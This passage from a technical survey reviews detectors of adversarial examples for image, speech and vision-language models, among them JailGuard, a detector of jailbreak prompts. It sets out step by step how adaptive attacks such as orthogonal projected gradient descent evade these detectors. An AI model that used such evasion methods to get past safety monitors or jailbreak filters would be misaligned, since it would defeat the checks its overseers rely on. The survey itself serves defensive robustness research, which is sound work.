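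The detector caught 95.00% of 21,673 successful static examples and flagged 2.13% of legitimate images. About 80% of those examples came from MNIST. Calculated from the published counts, the detection rate was 96.1% with 1.0% false positives on MNIST, and 90.7% with 6.9% on ImageNet. As with feature squeezing, FGSM was the hardest attack to catch on photographs, and the detector missed 21% of its examples at a strength of 2 on the 0–255 scale. The Carlini-Wagner examples had confidence margins of at most 4, far below the margins that Sharma and Chen later used against feature squeezing.

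Liang and colleagues ran an adaptive test by changing the L2 Carlini-Wagner attack to accept an image only if the model gave the filtered copy the same wrong label. The attack succeeded on 67.37% of 1,000 MNIST digits. They presented this as a sign that the detector makes attacks harder, because attacks on other detectors had succeeded nearly 100% of the time. But the attack had no distortion limit, so its failures were probably due more to the search than to the detector, as with the 68% result against feature squeezing. They reported no adaptive test on photographs.

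Attackers may also be able to exploit the entropy rule by changing an image's entropy. Suppose 80% of a digit's pixels are black. Spreading those pixels evenly over the 64 darkest shades changes none of them by more than 0.25 and raises the entropy to about 5.5. The detector would then switch from two shades to six. In the developers' trials, rounding to six shades caught only 7% of FGSM examples on MNIST, compared with 94% for two shades. The detector would also smooth such an image, which might make up for some of the loss, but Liang and colleagues did not test this attack.

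### Comparing an image with edited copies

A face remains recognisable when the person smiles a little more. Wang, Nepal and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Detection by Latent Style Transformations*, built a detector on that observation. It uses a generator, a neural network that produces realistic images from short lists of numbers called latent codes:

1. An encoder network converts the incoming image into a latent code.
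2. The detector shifts the code by small amounts along a direction that controls one irrelevant feature, such as a smile or the thickness of a pen stroke.
3. The generator turns each shifted code into an edited copy of the image.
4. The classifier labels the copies, and the detector computes the share that keep the original's label.
5. If that share is below a threshold set on legitimate images, the detector rejects the image.

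This method takes much more preparation than feature squeezing. The generator has to match the kind of image, so a detector for faces can't check photographs of cars. Training a generator for faces of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels took about six days on eight GPUs. Once trained, the system took about 0.12 seconds to make 200 copies of a smaller face image, which were enough to detect at least 90% of static attacks.

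The detector caught nearly all adversarial examples from static attacks on MNIST and over 90% on face images. It detected 92% of Carlini-Wagner examples on face images while accepting 99.3% of legitimate ones.

To catch attackers who know how the detector works, Wang and colleagues replaced its simple threshold with classifiers trained on attacks aimed at the detector. These attacks first change the image until the classifier gets it wrong, then change it further to fool the detector. The new detector caught over 98% of these examples on MNIST with under 10% false positives, and over 80% on faces with under 20% false positives. In a separate test on faces, an attack that averaged over the random edits succeeded less than 20% of the time, compared with about 99% on an undefended classifier.

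Wang and colleagues argue that random noise in the generator and the complicated path from pixels to latent codes deprive an attacker of useful gradients. This is weak evidence of security, because rounding also removes gradients and attackers got past it by substituting a similar function that has them. The encoder and generator are neural networks, so most of the path already has gradients.

The encoder may be a weak point. An attacker could search for a small alteration to the input that makes the encoder produce a different person's latent code. The edited copies would then all show that person, and the predictions for them would match on the wrong label. The detector adjusts each code to make the rebuilt image resemble the input, which should make this attack harder, but an attacker could account for that step too. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that future attacks may defeat their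 detector.

The 2020 review *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* circumvented all thirteen defences it examined, even though their developers had tried adaptive attacks. The developers' tests were typically incomplete. No single attack strategy would have worked on every defence, so an attacker had to work out which parts of each one mattered and choose a loss that the optimiser could reduce. Wang and colleagues adapted the training method of one of these defences, a detector by Yin and colleagues, for their white-box version. This doesn't show that the newer detector fails too, but an outside attack would test it much better than its developers' own attacks.

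### A second classifier

The sensitivity inconsistency detector, which Tian and colleagues introduced in 2021, compares predictions from two classifiers. The second has the same design as the first but begins with a wavelet transform layer, which separates an image's coarse structure from its fine detail. For each class, the detector subtracts the second classifier's prediction from the first's, and uses these differences to decide whether to reject the image.

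Tian and colleagues conjectured that adversarial examples tend to lie near sharply curved parts of the boundary between classes. The two classifiers have slightly different boundaries, so they should disagree more often on adversarial examples than on legitimate images, which usually lie further away. In their tests, the detection AUC was at least 0.95 against every attack. Their results implied that at most 9% of attacks would succeed if no pixel changed by more than 0.01.

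Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021), in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, attacked this detector and three others using an improved search for adversarial images. With pixel changes of up to 0.031 (8 steps on the 0–255 scale), they reduced both the classifier's accuracy and the detection rate to 0%, at a 5% false positive rate. Even with changes limited to 0.01, their best attack made the classifier predict a wrong class they had chosen, and avoided detection, 93% of the time.

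### Why a weighted sum of two losses can get stuck

An attacker has to fool the classifier and the detector with one image. The usual approach adds the two losses together, as the 2017 attack on feature squeezing did:

total loss = classifier loss + λ × detector loss

The weight λ sets the balance between fooling the classifier and evading the detector. If λ is poorly chosen, the search can keep lowering the detector's score long after the image would pass, while the classifier still gives the correct label. Bryniarski and colleagues call this perturbation waste, because it uses the limited distortion on a goal the attack has already met.

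An image with only two pixels shows how narrow the useful range can be. Suppose the direction u = (1, 0) lowers the classifier loss fastest, and v = (−0.8, 0.6) lowers the detector loss fastest. The two directions largely oppose each other. Following the weighted sum means moving along u + λv, with these effects for a small step:

| λ | Progress against the classifier | Progress against the detector |
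|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.3 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 2 | −0.6 | 1.2 |

Only values of λ between 0.8 and 1.25 make progress on both fooling the classifier and evading the detector. If the detector's gradient becomes ten times as large later in the search, the useful range falls to 0.08 to 0.125. A value that worked at the start would then push the image back towards its correct label, so in the worst case no fixed λ works throughout the search.

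In the selective version of the attack, each step lowers only one loss, the classifier loss if the image doesn't yet have the target label and the detector loss if it does. This avoids having to choose λ, but each step can still undo the previous one when the two losses' gradients oppose each other.

Orthogonal projected gradient descent also removes the part of the step that would affect the other loss:

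1. Run the classifier and the detector on the current image and compute both gradients.
2. If the classifier doesn't give the target label, choose its gradient as a and the detector's as b. Otherwise, choose the detector's gradient as a and the classifier's as b.
3. Subtract from a its component along b, which leaves a − (a·b / b·b) × b.
4. Move the image a small step in the direction that lowers the chosen loss.
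5. If any pixel has changed by more than the limit, move it back to the limit. Then repeat from step 1.

In the two-pixel example, removing the part of u that lies along v leaves (0.36, 0.48). A step in this direction makes 0.36 of progress against the classifier and has no effect on the detector. Once the label is wrong, removing the part of v that lies along u leaves (0, 0.6), and a step in that direction lowers the detector loss without affecting the classifier.

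A step has "no effect" only if it is small, because the gradients change as the image changes. If the two gradients point in exactly opposite directions, the subtraction leaves no direction to step in. That is unlikely in an image with thousands of pixel values, because there are usually many directions that help one goal without harming the other.

The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded at a 5% false positive rate, using the better of the two versions where Bryniarski and colleagues tested both:

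| Detector | What it examines | Developers' tests | New attack, limit 0.01 | New attack, limit 0.031 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity inconsistency | Predictions of two classifiers | at most 9% | 93% | 100% |
| Honeypot | Activation patterns planted during training | 2% | 100% | 100% |
| Dense layer analysis | Activations in hidden layers | at most 13% | 83% | 100% |
| Steganalysis | Differences between neighbouring pixels | 3% | 99% | 100% |

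For the steganalysis detector, Bryniarski and colleagues replaced the final classifier with a small neural network, so this result mainly tests the pixel statistics the detector relies on. Removing the shared component didn't always help. On dense layer analysis at the 0.01 limit, the selective version succeeded 83% of the time, while the orthogonal version, which removes that component, succeeded only 37% of the time. Bryniarski and colleagues advise studying a defence before applying either method to it.

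They did not test feature squeezing, but their method suits it well. An attacker could use the largest L1 score as the detector loss and stop reducing it once it falls below the threshold. This would be a stronger test of the MNIST detector within the 0.3 limit than clipping the changes afterwards, as Xu and colleagues did.

### Training a second model on adaptive attacks

Defenders can train detectors on the same attacks. In *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure*, Lapid, Dubin and Sipper (2024) leave the classifier unchanged and train only the detector, using selective and orthogonal attacks that try to fool both models. They report large improvements against adaptive attacks across six detector designs on CIFAR-10, SVHN and ImageNet.

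*Learning to Verify*, published in November 2026, applies this kind of training to a comparison of predictions. A second model, the verifier, starts as a copy of the classifier and trains on examples that mislead the classifier and are hard for the verifier. At test time, the classifier predicts a label, and the detector's score is one minus the verifier's probability for that label. When the classifier gives its label a probability of 1, this score is half the L1 distance between the two models' prediction vectors.

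On CIFAR-10, with pixel changes limited to 8 steps, about 57% of successful targeted examples got past the detector at a false positive rate of 5.6%. Four simpler detectors, which looked at the classifier's confidence or internal activations, let through 98% to 100% under direct attack. Nearly all of the improvement came from training one of the two models on adaptive attacks, which target the comparison itself. In one set of tests, the full method let through 53.8%, while the same pair of models without this training let through 99.8%.

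The detector also protected against only a narrow range of attacks. A Carlini-Wagner attack with an L2 limit of 3.0 got 96% of its examples past it. That limit allows a larger total change than changing every value in a CIFAR-10 image by 8 steps, which gives an L2 distance of 1.74. The drop in detection therefore reflects larger distortion as well as a different kind of attack.

### Prime rounding with secret bits

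*Provable Adversarial Detection*, from October 2026, combines a new form of rounding with mathematical guarantees. It multiplies each pixel value by a power of ten, drops any remaining decimals, and moves the result to a neighbouring prime number. A secret bit for each pixel determines whether that is the prime below or above. With two decimal places, 0.38 becomes 38, which lies between the primes 37 and 41. The pixel becomes 0.37 if its secret bit is 0 and 0.41 if it is 1. Changing the original pixel to 0.385 has no effect, because it still becomes 38.

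The detector looks at the image's neighbours in two spaces instead of classifying the rounded copy. The first space uses the network's internal features, where images of the same class cluster together. The second uses the prime-rounded pixels. An adversarial alteration moves the image towards the wrong class in the first space, but should leave its neighbours in the second mostly unchanged.

The detector compares the neighbourhoods using the Gromov-Wasserstein distance, which compares the distances between points within each space. Three neighbours at distances of 3, 4 and 5 from one another in both spaces would score 0, a perfect match, even though the two spaces have different coordinates. The detector also compares the neighbours' class labels. It repeats these measurements with the average positions of large groups of images, and a trained classifier uses the resulting six numbers to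 make a decision.

The detector was over 95% accurate against 12 of 13 static attacks, well above feature squeezing in the same tests. It reached only 85.7% on Gaussian blur, which distorts both spaces in similar ways. The developers, mainly at Fujitsu Research, also tested two adaptive attacks designed to keep the spaces consistent. The attackers knew the detector's design but not its secret bits, so they had to optimise over possible values of those bits. Detection stayed between 84% and 90% on CIFAR-10 and two collections of small greyscale images.

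It is unclear how much the secrecy contributes. The paper uses four decimal places as an example of a practical setting. The largest gap between neighbouring primes below 10,000 is 36, so a secret bit can change a pixel by at most 0.0036, less than one step on the 0–255 scale. Changing every secret bit for a CIFAR-10 image would move the rounded copy by an L2 distance of at most 0.2. With this setting, an attacker could probably predict the image's neighbours quite well from the original pixels, without accounting for the rounding.

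The theorems have a similar gap between what they guarantee and what a defender needs. One gives a minimum mismatch for an adversarial image:

GW² ≥ 2θ(1 − θ) × (γ − D)² if γ is greater than D, and 0 otherwise

Here GW is the Gromov-Wasserstein distance. The theorem splits the image's neighbours in the feature space into a near group and a far group. θ is the share of neighbours in the far group, γ is the gap between the two groups, and D is the width of the neighbourhood in the prime-rounded space. In one example, the researchers measured a gap of 3.567. If half the neighbours are in the far group and D is 2, the mismatch is at least 1.23. If D is 4, the theorem gives no useful lower bound on the mismatch.

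An attacker can try to make γ small by moving the image into the middle of the wrong class, where its neighbours are all at similar distances. The other guarantees also depend on conditions, including an assumption about how strongly the network's features respond to small changes. The paper describes its results as local and dependent on these assumptions. They show when a mismatch must occur, but not that every successful attack creates one.

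An outside test should therefore give the attacker the secret bits, then repeat the attack without them to measure how much secrecy helps the defence. It should use the selective and orthogonal methods as well as a weighted loss, and include adversarial images whose internal features closely match those of a real image from the target class. Such images could be hard to detect because the prime-rounded space may give little direct evidence of the correct class. The developers report that even legitimate images have neighbours from nearly all classes in that space.

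### What robust detection implies about classification

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that detection has only a limited advantage over correct classification. Suppose a detector labels an image correctly and, for every alteration within a distance ε, either rejects the altered image or still labels it correctly. Anyone with unlimited computing power could turn this detector into a classifier that labels every alteration within ε/2 correctly:

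1. Run the detector on the altered image. If the detector accepts it, return its label.
2. If the detector rejects it, search all images within ε/2 of the altered image for one that the detector accepts.
3. Return the label of that image.

The search always finds an image, because the detector accepts the original, which is within ε/2 of the altered image. Any other image it finds is also within ε/2 of the altered image, and so at most ε from the original. Within that distance, the detector accepts only correctly labelled images. Similarly, a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct about half as many.

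Searching every nearby image is far too slow in practice. But the construction needs no extra training data, and the evidence suggests that robust classifiers are limited more by a lack of data than by a lack of computing power. A detector with very strong results therefore implies a surprisingly robust, if slow, classifier. Either its developers have made a breakthrough in classification or they tested the detector against attacks that were too weak.

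To compare a detector with existing classifiers, Tramèr used a simple lower bound:

robust accuracy with detection ≥ 100% − false positives − missed attacks − ordinary classification errors

Suppose a CIFAR-10 detector flags 5% of legitimate images, misses 5% of attacks within 8 steps, and protects a classifier with a 5% error rate. The bound then implies that a classifier can reach 85% accuracy against changes of up to 4 steps. In 2021, the best such classifier trained without extra data reached about 79%.

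The reported results for 12 of 14 published detectors implied a classifier more robust than the best available. One of these detectors was feature squeezing on ImageNet, with an implied accuracy of at least 67%, compared with 54% for the best classifier. That comparison depends on how the errors are counted. The NDSS paper reports 30.3% ordinary errors, 8.33% false positives and up to 8.5% missed L2 Carlini-Wagner examples, which give a bound of only 53% to 61%. In any case, Xu and colleagues measured static attacks, while the theorem applies to the worst possible attack.

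The check can also expose weak adaptive tests. One detector's developers reported catching at least 95% of adaptive attacks on MNIST with an L2 limit of 8.9. Tramèr points out that this limit exceeds the average distance between a digit and the nearest image of a different digit, so an attacker could often replace the first image with the second. The attack the developers used must therefore have been far from the strongest possible.

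Results with mathematical guarantees support the factor of two. A CIFAR-10 classifier from 2020 had a guaranteed accuracy of 39% against changes of up to 4 steps, and a detector from 2021 had 37% against changes of up to 8 steps. This is almost exactly what the theorem predicts.

A detector can pass this check and still be vulnerable to attack. The results for the sensitivity inconsistency detector at a limit of 0.01 implied a robust accuracy of about 80%, after subtracting 6% for ordinary errors, 5% for false positives and 9% for successful attacks. By Tramèr's reduction, that corresponds to a classifier with 80% accuracy at a limit of 0.005. The claim would have looked plausible, because the best classifier already reached 85% at 0.008. But Bryniarski and colleagues got 93% of their attacks past the detector at a limit of 0.01.

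## Comparing outputs in speech recognition and multimodal models

An image classifier outputs one number per class, so a detector can subtract one prediction from another. A speech recogniser or a chatbot returns a sentence, so the defender must decide what counts as a large difference between two sentences.

Xu and colleagues tested only image classifiers, but ended their paper with two ideas for other kinds of input. One was to lower the sampling rate of audio, which earlier researchers had found helped against adversarial voice commands. The other was to correct the spelling of a message before a filter checks it for abuse.

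The spelling idea can use the existing L1 score because the filter still outputs a class. If the filter gives a misspelled insult a 0.2 probability of being abusive and the corrected version 0.9, the L1 score across the two classes is 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4, which is above the threshold of every final image detector. The sampling idea needs a new score because a speech recogniser outputs a transcript.

### WaveGuard's transformations

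Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues (2021), in *WaveGuard*, built a detector that transforms a recording, runs the speech recogniser on both versions and compares the two transcripts. They tested five transformations, one at a time:

- Downsampling reduces the recording from 16,000 samples per second to 6,000, then estimates the missing samples by interpolation.
- Quantisation rounds each sample to 6 bits, which is bit-depth reduction for sound.
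- Filtering finds the typical centre of the recording's frequencies, then turns down those above 1.5 times that value or below a tenth of it.
- Mel inversion reduces the recording to the changing loudness of 80 frequency bands, spaced to match human hearing, and rebuilds a waveform from them.
- Linear predictive coding (LPC) describes each sample as a weighted sum of the previous 20 plus a remainder. It keeps the weights, which roughly capture the shape of the speaker's vocal tract, and replaces the remainder with random noise.

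As with colour photographs, quantisation scrambles small changes more than it removes them. 16-bit audio samples range from about −32,768 to 32,768, and rounding to 6 bits leaves 64 levels roughly 1,000 apart. Mel inversion and LPC change the waveform much more, because they discard most of it and rebuild it from a summary of what a listener needs.

### Scoring two transcripts

The score is the character error rate:

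character error rate = edit distance / length of the longer transcript

The edit distance is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one transcript into the other. A score of 0 means the transcripts are identical, and the maximum is 1.

In one of Hussain and colleagues' examples, the speaker says "this is no place for you", but the recogniser transcribes the altered recording as "hey google". After Mel inversion is applied to the recording, the recogniser returns the speaker's words. Turning the 10 characters of the false transcript into the 24 of the true one takes 19 edits, so the score is 19/24, or 0.79. For an unaltered recording of another sentence, all five transformations leave the transcript unchanged, so the score is 0.

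A more robust attack produced the transcript "hey google cancel my medical appointment". Quantisation changed only one word, turning "google" into "de laggle". The two transcripts differ by 6 character edits, which divided by the longer transcript's 43 characters gives a score of 0.14, so the detector would need a fairly low threshold to catch the attack. Downsampling the same recording garbled nearly the whole command.

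Unlike the L1 score, the character error rate does not use the recogniser's confidence. It also gives every character the same weight, regardless of its effect on the meaning. If an attack changes "do not open the door" to "do now open the door" and the transformation undoes the change, the score is only 0.05. A legitimate recording could easily score as high if the transformation removes a letter or two from its transcript. The targeted attacks in WaveGuard's tests were easier to catch because their commands had little in common with what the speaker said.

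### What WaveGuard caught

The static tests used 100 recordings from Mozilla's Common Voice collection and two recognisers, DeepSpeech and Lingvo. Three attacks aimed at a chosen command. Carlini and Wagner made the first, and Qin and colleagues made the other two, one designed to be inaudible and one to survive being played in a room. The fourth, a universal attack, adds the same noise to every recording and only tries to spoil the transcript. The table gives the share of recordings, adversarial and legitimate together, that the detector sorted correctly:

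| Transformation | Carlini and Wagner | Qin, inaudible | Qin, robust | Universal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Downsampling | 100% | 100% | 100% | 88% |
| Quantisation | 98.5% | 99% | 95% | 88% |
| Filtering | 99.5% | 100% | 100% | 86% |
| Mel inversion | 100% | 100% | 100% | 92% |
| LPC | 100% | 100% | 100% | 83% |

The universal attack was the hardest to detect with every transformation. Hussain and colleagues explain that it distorts the original sentence instead of replacing it with a very different one.

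The detector must run the recogniser twice, but the two runs can happen in parallel. On an ordinary processor, DeepSpeech took 2.5 seconds per recording on average. The transformations took between 0.001 seconds for quantisation and 0.78 seconds for LPC.

### The adaptive test on speech

Hussain and colleagues also attacked their own detector with full knowledge of it. With x for the recording, δ for the alteration, g for the transformation and τ for the command the attacker wants, they minimised:

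ℓ(x + δ, τ) + ℓ(g(x + δ), τ)

The loss ℓ is small when the recogniser is likely to output the command, so the attack pushes both transcripts towards the same wrong sentence. The attack also limits how far any sample can change and tightens that limit after each success. For quantisation and filtering, the team got the gradients from the identity version of BPDA. This didn't work for Mel inversion or LPC, so they wrote versions of those transformations with usable gradients.

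The table shows the average largest change to a sample at which each detector's AUC fell below 0.5, the value for random guessing. Loudness is relative to the speech, and −31 decibels is roughly the gap between a person talking and the background noise of a quiet room.

| Transformation | Largest change | Relative loudness | Detector's AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (recogniser alone) | 81 | −45.3 dB | |
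| Filtering | 92 | −44.1 dB | 0.45 |
| Quantisation | 215 | −36.7 dB | 0.11 |
| Downsampling | 342 | −32.7 dB | 0.31 |
| LPC | 2,167 | −16.7 dB | 0.21 |
| Mel inversion | 2,461 | −15.1 dB | 0.48 |

Filtering barely made the attack harder. Downsampling, the method Xu and colleagues had suggested, roughly quadrupled the distortion the attacker needed, but the added noise was still quieter than the background sound in a quiet room. Mel inversion and LPC required 27 to 30 times the distortion needed against the recogniser alone, which a listener would clearly hear.

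This is a better result than the simple image squeezers achieved against adaptive attacks. One reason may be that the attacker has to control a whole sentence on both copies, rather than just one label as in image classification. Mel inversion and LPC also keep mainly what people hear in speech, so an alteration has to be audible to survive them.

The distortions for Mel inversion and LPC are still only upper limits. When the largest change was capped at 500, the detector's AUC was 0.97 with Mel inversion and 0.94 with LPC. But the attack produced the exact command from only 34% and 43% of the untransformed recordings, respectively, although an average change of 81 had been enough for every recording without a detector. Many of the recordings used to calculate those AUCs had therefore not produced the exact command. The added second loss may have diverted the search from its main goal, a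 problem that Bryniarski and colleagues' selective attack addresses on images.

The adaptive test also covered only targeted attacks, so it doesn't show how much distortion an adaptive attacker would need just to spoil a transcript. Another reason for caution is an earlier speech detector by Yang and colleagues, which compared the transcript of the first part of a recording with the matching part of the full transcript. They tested it against adaptive attacks, but according to Hussain and colleagues, other researchers later fooled it every time with very little added noise.

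### JailGuard's comparison of responses

Attackers also write prompts, or alter images, to get around a language model's safeguards or divert it from its task. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *JailGuard*, try to detect both kinds of attack by checking whether the model's responses stay consistent when the input changes slightly:

1. Make eight variants of the prompt or image, each with a random alteration.
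2. Run the model on every variant.
3. Turn each response into a list of numbers by averaging the word vectors, which place words with similar uses close together.
4. Compute the similarity of every pair of responses, so that each response has a row of eight similarities.
5. Scale each row to sum to 1, and measure how far every two rows differ.
6. Flag the input if any difference reaches 0.02 for text or 0.025 for images, or if every response is a refusal.

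The difference between two scaled rows P and Q is their Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is 0 when they are identical:

D(P‖Q) = Σₖ P(k) × ln(P(k) / Q(k))

If seven responses are identical and the eighth differs, the largest divergence depends on how similar the eighth is to the others. It is about 0.002 at a similarity of 0.9, 0.03 at 0.7, and 0.23 at 0.4. A single odd response can therefore trigger the text detector once its similarity falls below about 0.75. This resembles the maximum rule in feature squeezing, except that JailGuard compares responses to the altered copies with each other, not with the response to the original.

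For images, the default mix of alterations is random rotation, blurring and posterisation (bit-depth reduction). For text, the default is to insert punctuation, insert a meaningless marker (mostly into sentences that repeat the prompt's most common words), or translate the prompt into another language and back.

Zhang and colleagues tested the text version on GPT-3.5 and the image version on MiniGPT-4, an early model that answers questions about pictures. The false positive rates below follow from their published figures:

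| Input | Legitimate inputs | Attacks | Detection rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 6,000 | 4,000 | 86.1% | 13.8% |
| Images with text | 600 | 400 | 88.3% | 20.7% |

Posterisation alone caught 75.8% of the image attacks, with 18.3% false positives. The false positive rates for both images and text are high for everyday use. If 100 of 10,000 text prompts were attacks, the detector would catch about 86 of them but also flag about 1,370 legitimate prompts. The results may be somewhat optimistic, because Zhang and colleagues tuned the threshold and the mix of alterations on 70% of the data, then reported results for all of it.

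Comparing what the responses say catches attacks that a simpler check misses. When the researchers kept the same text variants but checked the eight responses only for refusals and combined the results into one verdict, the detection rate fell to 41.8% and the false positive rate fell to about 4.8%.

The eight extra responses use 3,600 to 4,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), or about one cent at GPT-3.5's prices. Generating them in parallel takes about as long as generating one response, 1 to 2 seconds, but needs about 25% more memory on MiniGPT-4. Zhang and colleagues recommend four to six variants when resources are limited, which is still more than the two or three extra runs of the image detectors. Writing a response also takes far more computation than classifying a small image.

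### Ordinary variation in generated text

An ordinary image classifier gives the same prediction whenever it receives the same image, so any difference after squeezing comes from the squeezer. A chatbot usually picks its words partly at random, and many questions have more than one good answer, so its responses can differ even if nobody has altered the prompt.

One legitimate prompt in JailGuard's tests was a request for names for a friendly group on the messaging service Telegram. The model suggested very different names each time, and the detector flagged the prompt. Another was the question of whether Antarctica is at the North or South Pole. Most responses were nearly the same, but a few gave the same answer in very different words, which raised the divergence to 0.11, more than five times the threshold. By contrast, the divergence for a request for code that imitates a chat window was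 at most 0.013.

Raising the threshold doesn't remove the overlap between legitimate prompts and attacks. For most text alterations, accuracy stayed around 80% for thresholds between 0.01 and 0.1.

Adding variants raises the detection rate but also the risk of false alarms. On a sample of the text data, going from 2 variants to 32 raised the detection rate from 66% to 100%. But 32 responses form 496 pairs, compared with 28 for eight responses, and one unusual pair is enough for the detector to flag a legitimate prompt. With most alterations, accuracy peaked between 6 and 14 variants and then fell.

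The result also depends on the text score. The character error rate between two differently worded answers about Antarctica would be high. Averaged word vectors are less sensitive to rewording, but they don't capture word order, so "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" get the same vector. Neither score directly measures whether two responses mean the same thing.

A defender could estimate the ordinary variation by running the unaltered prompt several times, then flag only inputs whose variants disagree more than those repeats do, but this would take still more model calls. Zhang and colleagues instead suggest a separate filter for open-ended prompts, which they leave to future work. The detector also accepts some harmful requests that look mild enough for the model to answer all the variants in much the same way.

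JailGuard's adaptive test was very narrow. Using 200 text attacks, Zhang and colleagues tried to mislead only the step that selects which sentences to alter most heavily. The detection rate fell from 90% to 84% for one kind of alteration and from 84% to 82.5% for another. The researchers did not test an attack designed to keep the responses consistent, which an attacker would need to defeat the comparison, and they reported no adaptive test on images.

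### Feature squeezing on vision-language models

Vision-language models split an image into hundreds of visual tokens. To save computation, some systems compress this input by dropping or merging most of the tokens before the language model uses them. Yan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Feature-Aware Token Attack for Compression-Triggered Stealthy Failures in Large Vision-Language Models*, studied images altered so that the model answers correctly with all the tokens but incorrectly after compression. They used feature squeezing as one of three detectors, mainly to test how easily their attack, FATA, could be detected.

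Their version of feature squeezing scores the answers for the original and transformed images against the known correct answer, then measures the difference between the scores. It doesn't compare the two answers with each other. A deployed system couldn't compute this difference because it would need the correct answer in advance.

The score also misses some disagreements. Suppose the correct answer is "red". If the model outputs "red" before the transformation and "blue" after it, the credit falls from 1 to 0. If it outputs "green" and then "blue", neither answer gets credit, so the score is 0 even though the answers differ. Comparing the words directly would catch the second case, but it might also flag a harmless change from "red" to "dark red".

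The table gives detection rates at a 5% false positive rate on LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open vision-language model. The attacks changed no pixel by more than 2 steps on the 0–255 scale. The second column shows how much of the model's original accuracy remained when it used all 576 visual tokens.

| Attack | Accuracy kept with all tokens | Feature squeezing | Feature distance | Activation monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
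| FATA | 96.3% | 2.4% | 13.4% | 49.7% |
| CAA | 89.8% | 2.7% | 46.8% | 53.3% |
| Attention only | 66.7% | 6.4% | 27.8% | 80.1% |
| CAGE | 36.6% | 14.7% | 64.7% | 69.4% |

The feature-distance detector measures how far an image's internal features lie from those of ordinary images. The activation monitor tracks changes at several stages of the model, using a direction learned from attention-only examples, which makes attention-only attacks the easiest for it to detect.

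Feature squeezing had the lowest detection rate against all four attacks. It flagged FATA and CAA examples less often than the 5% allowed for legitimate images. The coarse score may be part of the reason, since an answer to a multiple-choice question gets either full credit or none, which leaves few possible thresholds.

Yan and colleagues also tested feature squeezing with all the visual tokens in place. FATA and CAA are designed to leave the model's answer correct in that setting, so a detector based on unstable answers has little to detect. Feature squeezing caught CAGE most often, and CAGE is the attack that does the most damage to the model's answers before compression. Yan and colleagues reported no attack adapted to any of the detectors, so even these low detection rates were measured against static attacks.

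Comparing the model's answer using all the tokens with its answer after compression would test for this failure more directly, since compression discards detail as a squeezer does. But it would require running the model on all the tokens, which compression is supposed to avoid. It could also raise many false alarms, because the compression settings in the main tests were allowed to reduce the model's accuracy on unaltered images by up to a fifth.
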